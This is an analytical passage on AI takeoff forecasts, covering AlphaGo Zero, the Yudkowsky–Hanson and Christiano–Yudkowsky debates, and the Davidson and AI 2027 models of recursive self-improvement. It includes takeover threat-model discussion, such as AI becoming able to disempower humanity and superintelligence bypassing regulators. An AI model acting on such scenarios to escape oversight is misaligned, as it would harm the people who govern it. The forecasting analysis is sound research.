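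5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

In the fourth step, the algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1) and v is the network's forecast, so the first term grows as the forecast gets worse. The second term compares the search's probabilities π with the network's probabilities p, summed over all moves. The last term discourages very large weights θ, which helps keep the network from merely memorising its games.

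The loop works because the search plays much better than the network it relies on. Go programs are rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. The network therefore always has a stronger player to imitate, and each time it gets closer, the search improves too.

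In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games in three days, in batches of 25,000, so a new batch began about every 22 minutes. Only the network's skill at Go was improving. The learning algorithm, the search and the layout of the network stayed as people had designed them. A generation time that short would be alarming in an AI that improved its own design.

### What the human games were worth

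DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with several programs that had learned from people.

| Opponent | How the opponent learned | AlphaGo Zero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical network | Imitating human games only | Ahead within 24 hours |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play, over several months | Ahead after 36 hours; won 100–0 after 72 hours |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games and hand-made features, then the same self-play method | Won 89–11 after 40 days, with a larger network |

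The identical network provides the most direct test of how much human examples help. It learned from a large collection of amateur games and started out ahead of AlphaGo Zero. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54% correct against 49%, but it still lost. By this measure, human examples saved less than a day of training.

The test probably understates the value of human examples, because the human-trained network only imitated human play and never practised against itself. AlphaGo Master did both, and in January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master, which shows that a program without human examples can end up stronger than one that had them. We can't tell from that win how much time the examples saved Master, because Master also used hand-made features and the two programs may not have trained for equally long.

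People contributed much more through the design. Silver and colleagues tested two of their changes separately. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning roughly 97% of games. The designers also supplied the rules, a scoring system and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and they used a preliminary run to tune the search.

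The 36 hours therefore measure only how long the improvement took once it started. The starting date depended on two years of work at DeepMind after the match with Fan Hui, and on decades of research before that.

### AlphaZero and the hardware behind the short times

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) showed in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that the method also worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game, using the same network design and nearly the same settings. AlphaZero no longer assumed a symmetrical board, because that assumption is wrong for chess and shogi.

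| Game | Program to beat | Time to overtake it | Full training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days |

The fully trained chess version of AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero went from random moves to well beyond the human world champion's level in a few hours, while chess programs improved by hand took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the champion.

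AlphaZero needed far more hardware to train than to play. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each played their matches on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, whereas AlphaGo Lee had used 48. In training, AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games and 16 newer ones to adjust the weights. On four TPUs, generating the games from the first four hours of chess training would have taken about seven months, and generating those from the 30 hours of Go training would have taken more than four years.

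The same was true of AlphaGo Zero. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would have taken more than 12 years to play one after another, so about 1,500 must have been running at once. Another 64 graphics processors and 19 servers adjusted the weights. Both programs use simple methods, but training them took a lot of hardware.

The win over Stockfish is also hard to interpret because the two programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish used 44 ordinary processor cores and couldn't use TPUs. A commenter on a blog post about AlphaGo Zero estimated very roughly that AlphaZero had 5,000 times as much processing power in an earlier version of the match, and that Stockfish might have done as well with the same advantage. Silver and colleagues later found that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which only partly answers this objection.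 The objection matters less for how quickly AlphaZero became superhuman. Stockfish was already far better than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human players some time before the four hours were up.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the result

In the blog post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He recalled Hanson's view that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies, which should stop one project from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it from a few general parts.

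Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so far ahead that matches against people were hardly worth holding. No AI had redesigned itself to achieve this, and even his own argument, which relied on self-improvement, had not required such fast progress. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

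Hanson replied that he still doubted one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple tools that give superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most software combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually harder than finding the right tools. Hanson expected the same of broad AI, and had estimated that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries.

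Yudkowsky had already conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. But he argued that if AI needed parts from a whole economy of suppliers, we should see that in narrow systems too. This doesn't follow, since a narrow task may need only one good tool precisely because it is narrow, and doing many different tasks could still require many tools.

Hanson suggested a better test, which was to look at how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be. In comments under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, pointed to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without any special training. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger.

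This supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity, and Hanson's "centuries" now looks far too long. It supports a fast, local takeoff less strongly. Kokotajlo judged a year afterwards that GPT-3 had been about one or two years ahead of everyone else, which is a long lead for a company but far short of overtaking the world in weeks. The GPT models also learned from human writing, so they depended on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

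### Why Go suited the method

Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero could work out the consequences of any move without playing it on a real board. Every game also ended with a clear winner. Most problems outside games lack at least one of these advantages.

The simulator made the short training time possible, because a practice game took about 80 seconds. If each trial had taken a day, as a modest experiment in AI research might, 4.9 million trials would have taken about nine years, even with 1,500 running at once. A faster mind would not shorten the trials, although it might need fewer of them.

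AlphaGo Zero needed a great many games to learn. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000, less than a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The comparison is rough, because people also learn by studying problems and discussing games. David Silver, who led the research, said in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017) that to be more generally useful in the real world, the method would have to learn from less data and also work out the rules for itself. His colleague Demis Hassabis was fairly sure AlphaGo Zero could eventually learn rules, but thought it would "extend the learning time a lot".

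Some knowledge also can't be gained through practice alone. A third commenter noted that people who have never been to China can't deduce facts about it from their own experience if they ignore everything others have said or written about it. In Go, by contrast, a player can in principle discover everything worth knowing by playing.

The method should therefore transfer best to subjects where a computer can test answers easily and reliably. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with structured problems such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Other researchers later trained language models in programming and mathematics without human-written problems. The method suits AI research less well, because trials can be slow and it is often unclear whether an idea has worked.

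### How long people could still help at chess

Chess has a much longer record of another kind of human help, in which a person works with a finished program during a game. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *How To Become A Centaur* recounts that in 1998 Kasparov held the first game between teams of one human and one computer. Players call such a team a centaur.

Centaurs were still useful long after people could no longer compete alone. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2014 was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while computer players, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, "range far over 3000". Yet in a tournament that spring, centaurs were beating engines (chess programs) that played without human help. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that after 18 of 29 rounds, the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games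 against these engines.

That is 56% of the points, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 40. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, since 37 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs also had the white pieces slightly more often, and they only broke even against a private engine running on unusually powerful hardware. But Nickel, who directed the tournament, noted that centaurs had also come out ahead in a series of events between 2005 and 2008.

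The human partners mostly managed the analysis by comparing engines, preparing openings, choosing between moves that the engines rated equally and deciding which lines to analyze longer. In one game, a player missed a win by trusting engines that scored the position as a draw. Stockfish later took about three minutes to find the first move of the winning plan by itself, but once somebody entered that move and the obvious replies, it took only half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made the plan work.

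By 2017 this advantage had almost gone. After 20 games of a tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, two engines had 11.5 points each and the best centaurs had 11, according to the forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. In a later discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, a participant called Ozymandias still thought that centaurs were better, but by so little that playing as one was "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, another participant, observed that most wins had come from mistakes in prepared openings or from weak opponents.

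Close to nine in ten games in that tournament were draws, which makes any remaining human contribution hard to detect. If the best engines already play almost perfectly, even excellent advice can't win many more games. With that reservation, human help during games stopped making a clear difference sometime between 2014 and 2017, 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. A program has since taken over even the choice between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

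*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern's shorter estimate of "barely a decade" for chess, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 results. Gwern's estimate for Go was a year at best. Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in March 2016, so a strong human might still have caught some of its errors. By the following spring, Master was so far ahead that a human partner would probably have made it worse. Engines improved gradually in chess but abruptly in Go, and people remained useful for much longer in chess. In both games, people continued to design the programs after they could no longer improve the play.

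## 2018 to 2023: forecasts of gradual but fast progress

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI would improve gradually but very fast by ordinary standards, and that weaker systems would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. He was mainly concerned with the years before AI reaches human level, while most earlier estimates had focused on what happens afterward. Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023 made numerical estimates for related questions.

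### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano argued that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely capable one, because a worse version of a technology is easier to build. He also argued that the slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. If both claims are true, the world should already be changing quickly by the time superintelligence arrives. Christiano thought that most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

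Christiano proposed defining "slow takeoff" by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes a period when output grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of about 3%, at which doubling takes about 23 years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that Christiano's gradual takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view.

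A slow takeoff can also mean that AI affects the world earlier. Suppose superintelligence arrives in year 20 either way. If takeoff is fast, the economy may look normal until year 19. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI might double world output between years 14 and 18, so people would notice large changes several years sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may expect the large changes later too.

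Christiano's 2017 post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took from AD 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before growth slowed again. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before, so going straight from 20-year doublings to a one-year doubling would break the pattern. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) finds similar ratios in another set of figures, but mentions a possible jump of more than fourfold around the start of farming. The record contains only about a dozen doublings, and the early figures are rough estimates.

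Christiano thought the best argument against gradual progress was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, yet only humans do science, so a small improvement in a brain can apparently have an enormous effect. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that the circumstances were different. Evolution still produced a small change with huge consequences, so such changes exist, and AI developers might find one too.

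They disagreed about self-improvement for similar reasons. Christiano expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before one that was excellent at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He compared it to the small step from k = 0.999 to k = 1.001 in his reactor analogy.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a weakness in this test. AI could improve steadily for years while it was too small a part of the economy to affect total output. Suppose AI produces 0.01% as much as the rest of the economy, its output grows tenfold every year, and everything else stays the same. World output then grows by 0.1% in the first year, 0.9% in the second, 9% in the third, 82% in the fourth and 450% in the fifth. Although AI grew at the same rate throughout, anyone watching only total output would have had about a year's warning.

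### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in online chats that began in September 2021, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, starting with poor coding assistants and then slightly better ones. At some point, people and AI together would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. He also expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI, and thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

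Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow normally until AI abruptly ended it. He thought regulation would keep moderately capable AI from having much economic effect. He gave the example of vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day but could not sell without years of approvals. An AI that designed them in an hour would make little difference, but a superintelligence could bypass the regulators. Yudkowsky also thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype from outside the well-funded areas of research, as the Wright brothers' aircraft had been.

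Christiano agreed that his view depended on the opposite assumption, that the research leading to transformative AI would be so crowded and well funded that nobody could make a huge improvement everyone else had missed. By his estimate, Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year before AlphaGo, while DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in about five. After correcting for extra hardware and other factors, he still thought DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule. He explained this by the small number of people who had worked on Go before, which he thought made a large jump much more likely there than in an industry worth trillions.

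Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet that would separate their views, but most of the bets they considered did not. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, stagnated for five years or improved enormously in two. Christiano had more definite expectations, but Yudkowsky would not have been wrong if they came true. A year of 10% economic growth would have counted in Christiano's favor, but no similar event would have counted in Yudkowsky's favor before the world ended, and by then he could not collect on a bet.

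Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what existing results showed. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little practice, contradicted Christiano's view. The writer Gwern estimated that the previous method would have needed about four times as much practice. Christiano replied that he thought earlier improvements had been twofold and fourfold, and that few people were working on the problem.

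The labels "slow" and "fast" mixed a question about technology with one about society. Yudkowsky could accept that AI would improve gradually by some measures and still expect no economic warning, because he doubted that governments would let people use it widely. Christiano said this was the main thing he had learned from the first conversation. A test based on world output cannot separate the two questions, because output could stay flat if AI was weak or if nobody was allowed to use it.

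According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a slower takeoff should prepare by worrying less about getting every technical detail right in advance and working more on influencing governments and companies.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one bet, which Christiano described in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" because his probability was at least twice Christiano's, meaning that observers should double the weight they gave his views relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano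 would earn only about 0.13 bits, since 92% is not much more than 84%.

Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level in July 2025, under the same time limits as human contestants and without tools or internet access. AI had improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected. But the result is weak evidence on whether progress is smooth or jumpy, because a steady but steeper trend would also have produced it.

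### Cotra's date

Neither side of this debate had a method for estimating when takeoff would start. Cotra had proposed one in 2020, in a forecast called Biological Anchors. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) explains that it combined three quantities:

- how much compute it would take to train the AI with the algorithms of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount
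- how quickly the largest training runs grow as chips get cheaper and developers spend more.

Cotra based the first on biology, using estimates of the brain's computing power and of the computation involved in a lifetime of learning or in all of evolution. The resulting estimates varied enormously. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander gives the median as about 10<sup>35</sup> operations, at a time when the largest training runs used about 10<sup>24</sup>.

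In a simplified calculation, the gap is a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 36.5 doublings. If spending rises a thousandfold, that covers about 10 of them. If better algorithms and cheaper chips each contribute one doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra roughly assumed, the remaining 26.5 take about 33 years, which gives the mid-2050s when counted from 2022. Cotra's own median was about 2050, and by 2023 she had moved it to about 2040, partly because of Davidson's work.

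Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. He and others at MIRI thought somebody might discover a new kind of AI that worked much better than existing neural networks, which would make estimates based on those networks' compute needs irrelevant. This is a serious problem for anyone using Cotra's date to predict a simple AI, because her forecast allows for steady improvement in algorithms but can't be used to predict when someone will find a short algorithm that is thousands of times more efficient. Alexander also mentions the blogger Nostalgebraist's argument that, despite its many parameters, the forecast depended almost entirely on chips continuing to get cheaper.

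### Davidson's model of takeoff

Cotra's forecast left out the help that AI would give to AI research. Davidson added it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and used his model to estimate the length of takeoff as well as its date. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Davidson counted tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, although summaries often say "jobs". Diagnosing a leak is a cognitive task, for example, even though a plumber's job also involves physical work. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they did.

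Davidson first estimated how much more "effective compute" the second AI would need than the first. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of about 100, while comparisons between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about 100,000. AI might also be much better suited to some tasks than others, which would widen the gap.

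The model then calculates how AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the tasks. If AI does half of them, researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do much more work on its own half, because developers can run many copies. This extra work helps only up to a point, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Davidson's best guess was that if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

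| Share of tasks that AI does | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase, with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The full model lowers these limits somewhat, because research also needs equipment and computing power for experiments. Davidson expected AI research to be about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks.

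At each step of the simulation, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. The more tasks AI can do, the faster algorithms and chips improve and the economy grows, which makes the next training run larger. The model also assumes that investors start spending much more once AI can do about 6% of tasks. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034. In 2023, Alexander already considered that date far too late.

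| Version of the estimate | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, without AI help | 8 years |
| Full model, without AI help | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 years |

The second and third rows show that AI help reduces the time from 12 years with humans alone to 5, an average speed-up of 2.4. This differs slightly from the progress multiplier defined earlier, because Davidson let the workforce, spending and hardware grow in both cases, and AI also raised spending by enlarging the economy. The model doesn't estimate how long AI would take alone, since people keep doing whatever AI can't until the end.

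In the middle 80% of simulations, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own median was also three years, but he gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years. He did not account for an unusual effort to slow down, so the forecast is for unconstrained AI.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Davidson thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching professionals at every cognitive task to being far better than them at all of these tasks. Alexander quotes the calculation behind this. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of one researcher's work. Suppose a doubling is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI exists, and so takes 4 million years of work. A developer that had just spent four months training such an AI with 10<sup>32</sup> operations could run about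 100 million copies on a tenth of the machines used for training. The copies would do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed roughly a month.

This assumes that 100 million copies can divide the work efficiently and don't have to wait for experiments or long training runs. Davidson admitted such delays were possible but still expected superintelligence within a year.

It also assumes that training human-level AI takes a great deal of computation, which is why the developer has enough machines to run so many copies. According to the Open Philanthropy report, if training took fewer than 10<sup>28</sup> operations, there might not be enough copies to speed up research significantly. A simple AI trained on a small machine could therefore improve more slowly than one that took far more computation to train, unless it gained access to more hardware.

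### What moves Davidson's result

The forecast depends most on how much compute is needed to train human-level AI. Davidson's median estimate was 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms, and the median date for full automation in the simulations was 2043. Lowering the requirement to about 10<sup>31</sup> operations moved that date up to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

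The second factor is the gap between the 20% and 100% systems. If the requirement for the 100% system stays the same, a wider gap means the 20% system is easier to build. It then arrives sooner and has longer to help with research, so takeoff lasts longer but full automation comes earlier. This is a numerical version of Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff can mean earlier impact.

The next two settings are how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles and how much better software gets for each doubling of research effort. Alexander found that most changes to the settings in Davidson's interactive model moved the date but still produced an intelligence explosion. He could prevent it by assuming that extra researchers hardly help or that tasks AI can't do hold everything up, or by using the model's preset conservative assumptions.

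Those results show how the model behaves but not whether it is right. In the model, AI improves smoothly with more effective compute, and the time developers need to collect data or put a new AI to work is left out. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump in AI progress around human level at about 6%. Alexander suspected that people who forecast AI dates adjust their assumptions until the answer matches what others already believe. He worried less about this for forecasts of takeoff length, because there was no established opinion to match.

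Davidson also expected the use of AI to lag behind its abilities. Even if AI went from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, he expected companies to take about ten years to use safe AI for nearly all tasks. He thought this delay would be much shorter in AI research, which has fewer regulations and no customers to persuade. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity. Yudkowsky had expected a similar outcome, with little economic warning before AI became dangerous.

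### What AI researchers believed in 2023

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The team asked some of them how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, which could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The answer options ranged from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%), and slightly more than half of those asked chose "about even chance" or higher.

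The idea was therefore far from fringe among AI researchers, but their answers aren't a forecast of takeoff. The question was about what would happen to technology in general once AI was doing nearly all research, so it didn't cover when AI would reach that point or become superhuman. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong opinions about AI's future may have been more likely to reply.

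The survey's dates also depended heavily on wording. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

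## April to December 2025: the AI 2027 forecast and its revision

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it their best guess about what superhuman AI might look like. They published several forecasts alongside it, including estimates of when AI will automate coding and how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

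In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explained that the team worked on these two forecasts fairly late, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced how far apart the story's milestones are, but otherwise the forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning and did not produce the story.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

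The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts with a superhuman coder and ends with superintelligence. The two milestones in between are the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which does the best human researcher's job, and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up AI research (its progress multiplier).

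| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of 0 years; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

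The dates assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that training compute does not grow after that. The forecast is therefore about how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, which is roughly one year. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2032 and nothing else changed, the median date for superintelligence would be about April 2033.

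The human-only times add up to roughly 118 years, though medians of such skewed estimates don't add up exactly. In the forecast, people and AI together do the same work in about a year, so the timeline depends heavily on AI help.

### Dividing by a rising multiplier

The first gap would take people 4 years to close. If the multiplier stayed at 5, closing it would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years. If the multiplier were 25 from the start, it would take 0.16 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the multiplier rises geometrically, by the same factor for each equal amount of progress. The table below divides the gap into four equal parts, each of which would take people one year.

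| Part of the gap | Multiplier halfway through | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First human-only year | 6.1 | 60 days |
| Second | 9.1 | 40 days |
| Third | 13.7 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 20.4 | 18 days |

The total is 145 days, or about 0.4 years. For a gap of H human-only years, with a multiplier that rises from m to M, the general formula is

calendar time = (H ÷ m) × (1 − m/M) ÷ ln(M/m).

For the other two gaps, the formula gives 0.3 years and 0.16 years, the same as the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations. Each gap would take people about five times as long as the one before, but AI crosses each in less time than the last because the multiplier rises faster than the work gets harder. If AI never improved beyond the superhuman coder and the multiplier stayed at 5, the 118 years would shrink only to about 24, so the rest of the reduction comes from recursive self-improvement.

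Human help matters mainly in the first gap, which by these estimates is roughly the first five months of takeoff. In the forecast's main case, elite human scientists still decide which experiments to run during that time. Once an SAR takes over that work, human help with the research makes little difference.

The AI still needs an enormous amount of hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the leading company in 2027 to have the computing power of about 10 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. They estimated that 5% of it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, leaving most of the rest for training and experiments. The forecast is therefore little evidence about a simple AI on a small machine, even though it holds training compute fixed.

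### Where the estimates came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several ways in which a superhuman coder might fall short of an SAR:

- It might not fall short at all (15%), because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.
- It might need new training exercises that take no more computing power than before (25%), which would take people about 2 years.
- It might need exercises that take much more computing power (30%), so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms. They would need about 5 years.
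- It might have a deeper limitation, such as needing too many examples to learn from (30%). Solving that scientific problem would also take people about 5 years.

For the next gap, up to an SIAR, AI 2027 assumed that returns diminish, with each doubling of all the research done so far improving AI's research ability by the same factor. It also assumed that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take 10 years of human research, and matching the best would take 5 more. Those 5 years raise the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. An SIAR is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years of human research.

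This answer depends heavily on the 5-year estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for it was 1 to 25 years, and putting the ends of that range into the rule gives about 2 and 390 years. So nearly all the uncertainty in the second gap comes from one number, which they estimated largely by intuition.

The last gap, between an AI that is superhuman at AI research and one that is superhuman at everything else, is more speculative. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that closing it would take an improvement about 1.5 times as large as the step from SAR to SIAR, since many research skills should carry over to other fields. They thought their upper limit of a million years was probably too high, but conceivable if software progress slowed dramatically without more computing power.

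The multipliers also involved a lot of guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The coder would help by making experiments smaller, catching bugs before they waste computing power, and letting a company concentrate its chips on one project at a time. Multiplying rough estimates for these effects gave a multiplier of 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

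The same method gave 417 for the SAR, which they thought felt too high. They preferred a calculation with the following steps:

1. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time. An informal survey suggested that this would cut their hourly progress to about 22%, so overall progress would be about 7 times faster.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers would make progress another 3 times faster.
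3. Making every researcher as good as the best would add a factor of 2.5.
4. Having many copies of the same mind would lose some of this gain, because the copies would share blind spots. This brings the result down to about 26.

A separate survey, adjusted in a similar way, gave 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 and the surveys were tiny. The 22% came largely from six AI safety researchers, and the 2.5 from eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The separate survey had five respondents, all current or former employees of leading AI companies.

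Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second. Together, that is about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, but still very short compared with most earlier forecasts.

### Whether the slowest task sets the pace

One common objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If researchers spend 10% of their time on a task that AI can't speed up, research can't go more than 10 times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

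This is a serious problem for the forecast's larger multipliers. A multiplier of 250 is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up took at most about 10 minutes of a 40-hour week, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if it took at most a little over one minute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If half of their time goes into running experiments, which AI can't speed up, the objection implies that research could at most double in speed. But if AI chose experiments that were each ten times as informative, researchers would need only a tenth as many, and progress could be ten times faster.

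The reply works for tasks that people can do less of by choosing better, but some tasks, such as a long final training run, have to be completed however good the ideas are. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected artificial data to reduce one such bottleneck, collecting data from people.

The objection also gives more reason to doubt when the SAR will arrive than what it could do afterwards. By definition, an SAR does all of a researcher's job 30 times faster, so if some research skills are very hard to automate, it would probably arrive later but would not be slower once it exists. After that, the main limit is how many experiments the chips can run.

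The forecast then depends on how much better than people an AI could get at choosing experiments. In the survey of eight, the median answer implied that a company whose researchers all had the best judgement would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that this advantage levels off among the best people, and thought AI might eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best humans, but a roughly threefold difference among people is weak evidence for an improvement that large.

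### The start date and titotal's critique

The March 2027 date came from the story, but a separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported it. The forecast used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks that it has also timed people on. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon of leading models was doubling every 4.5 months.

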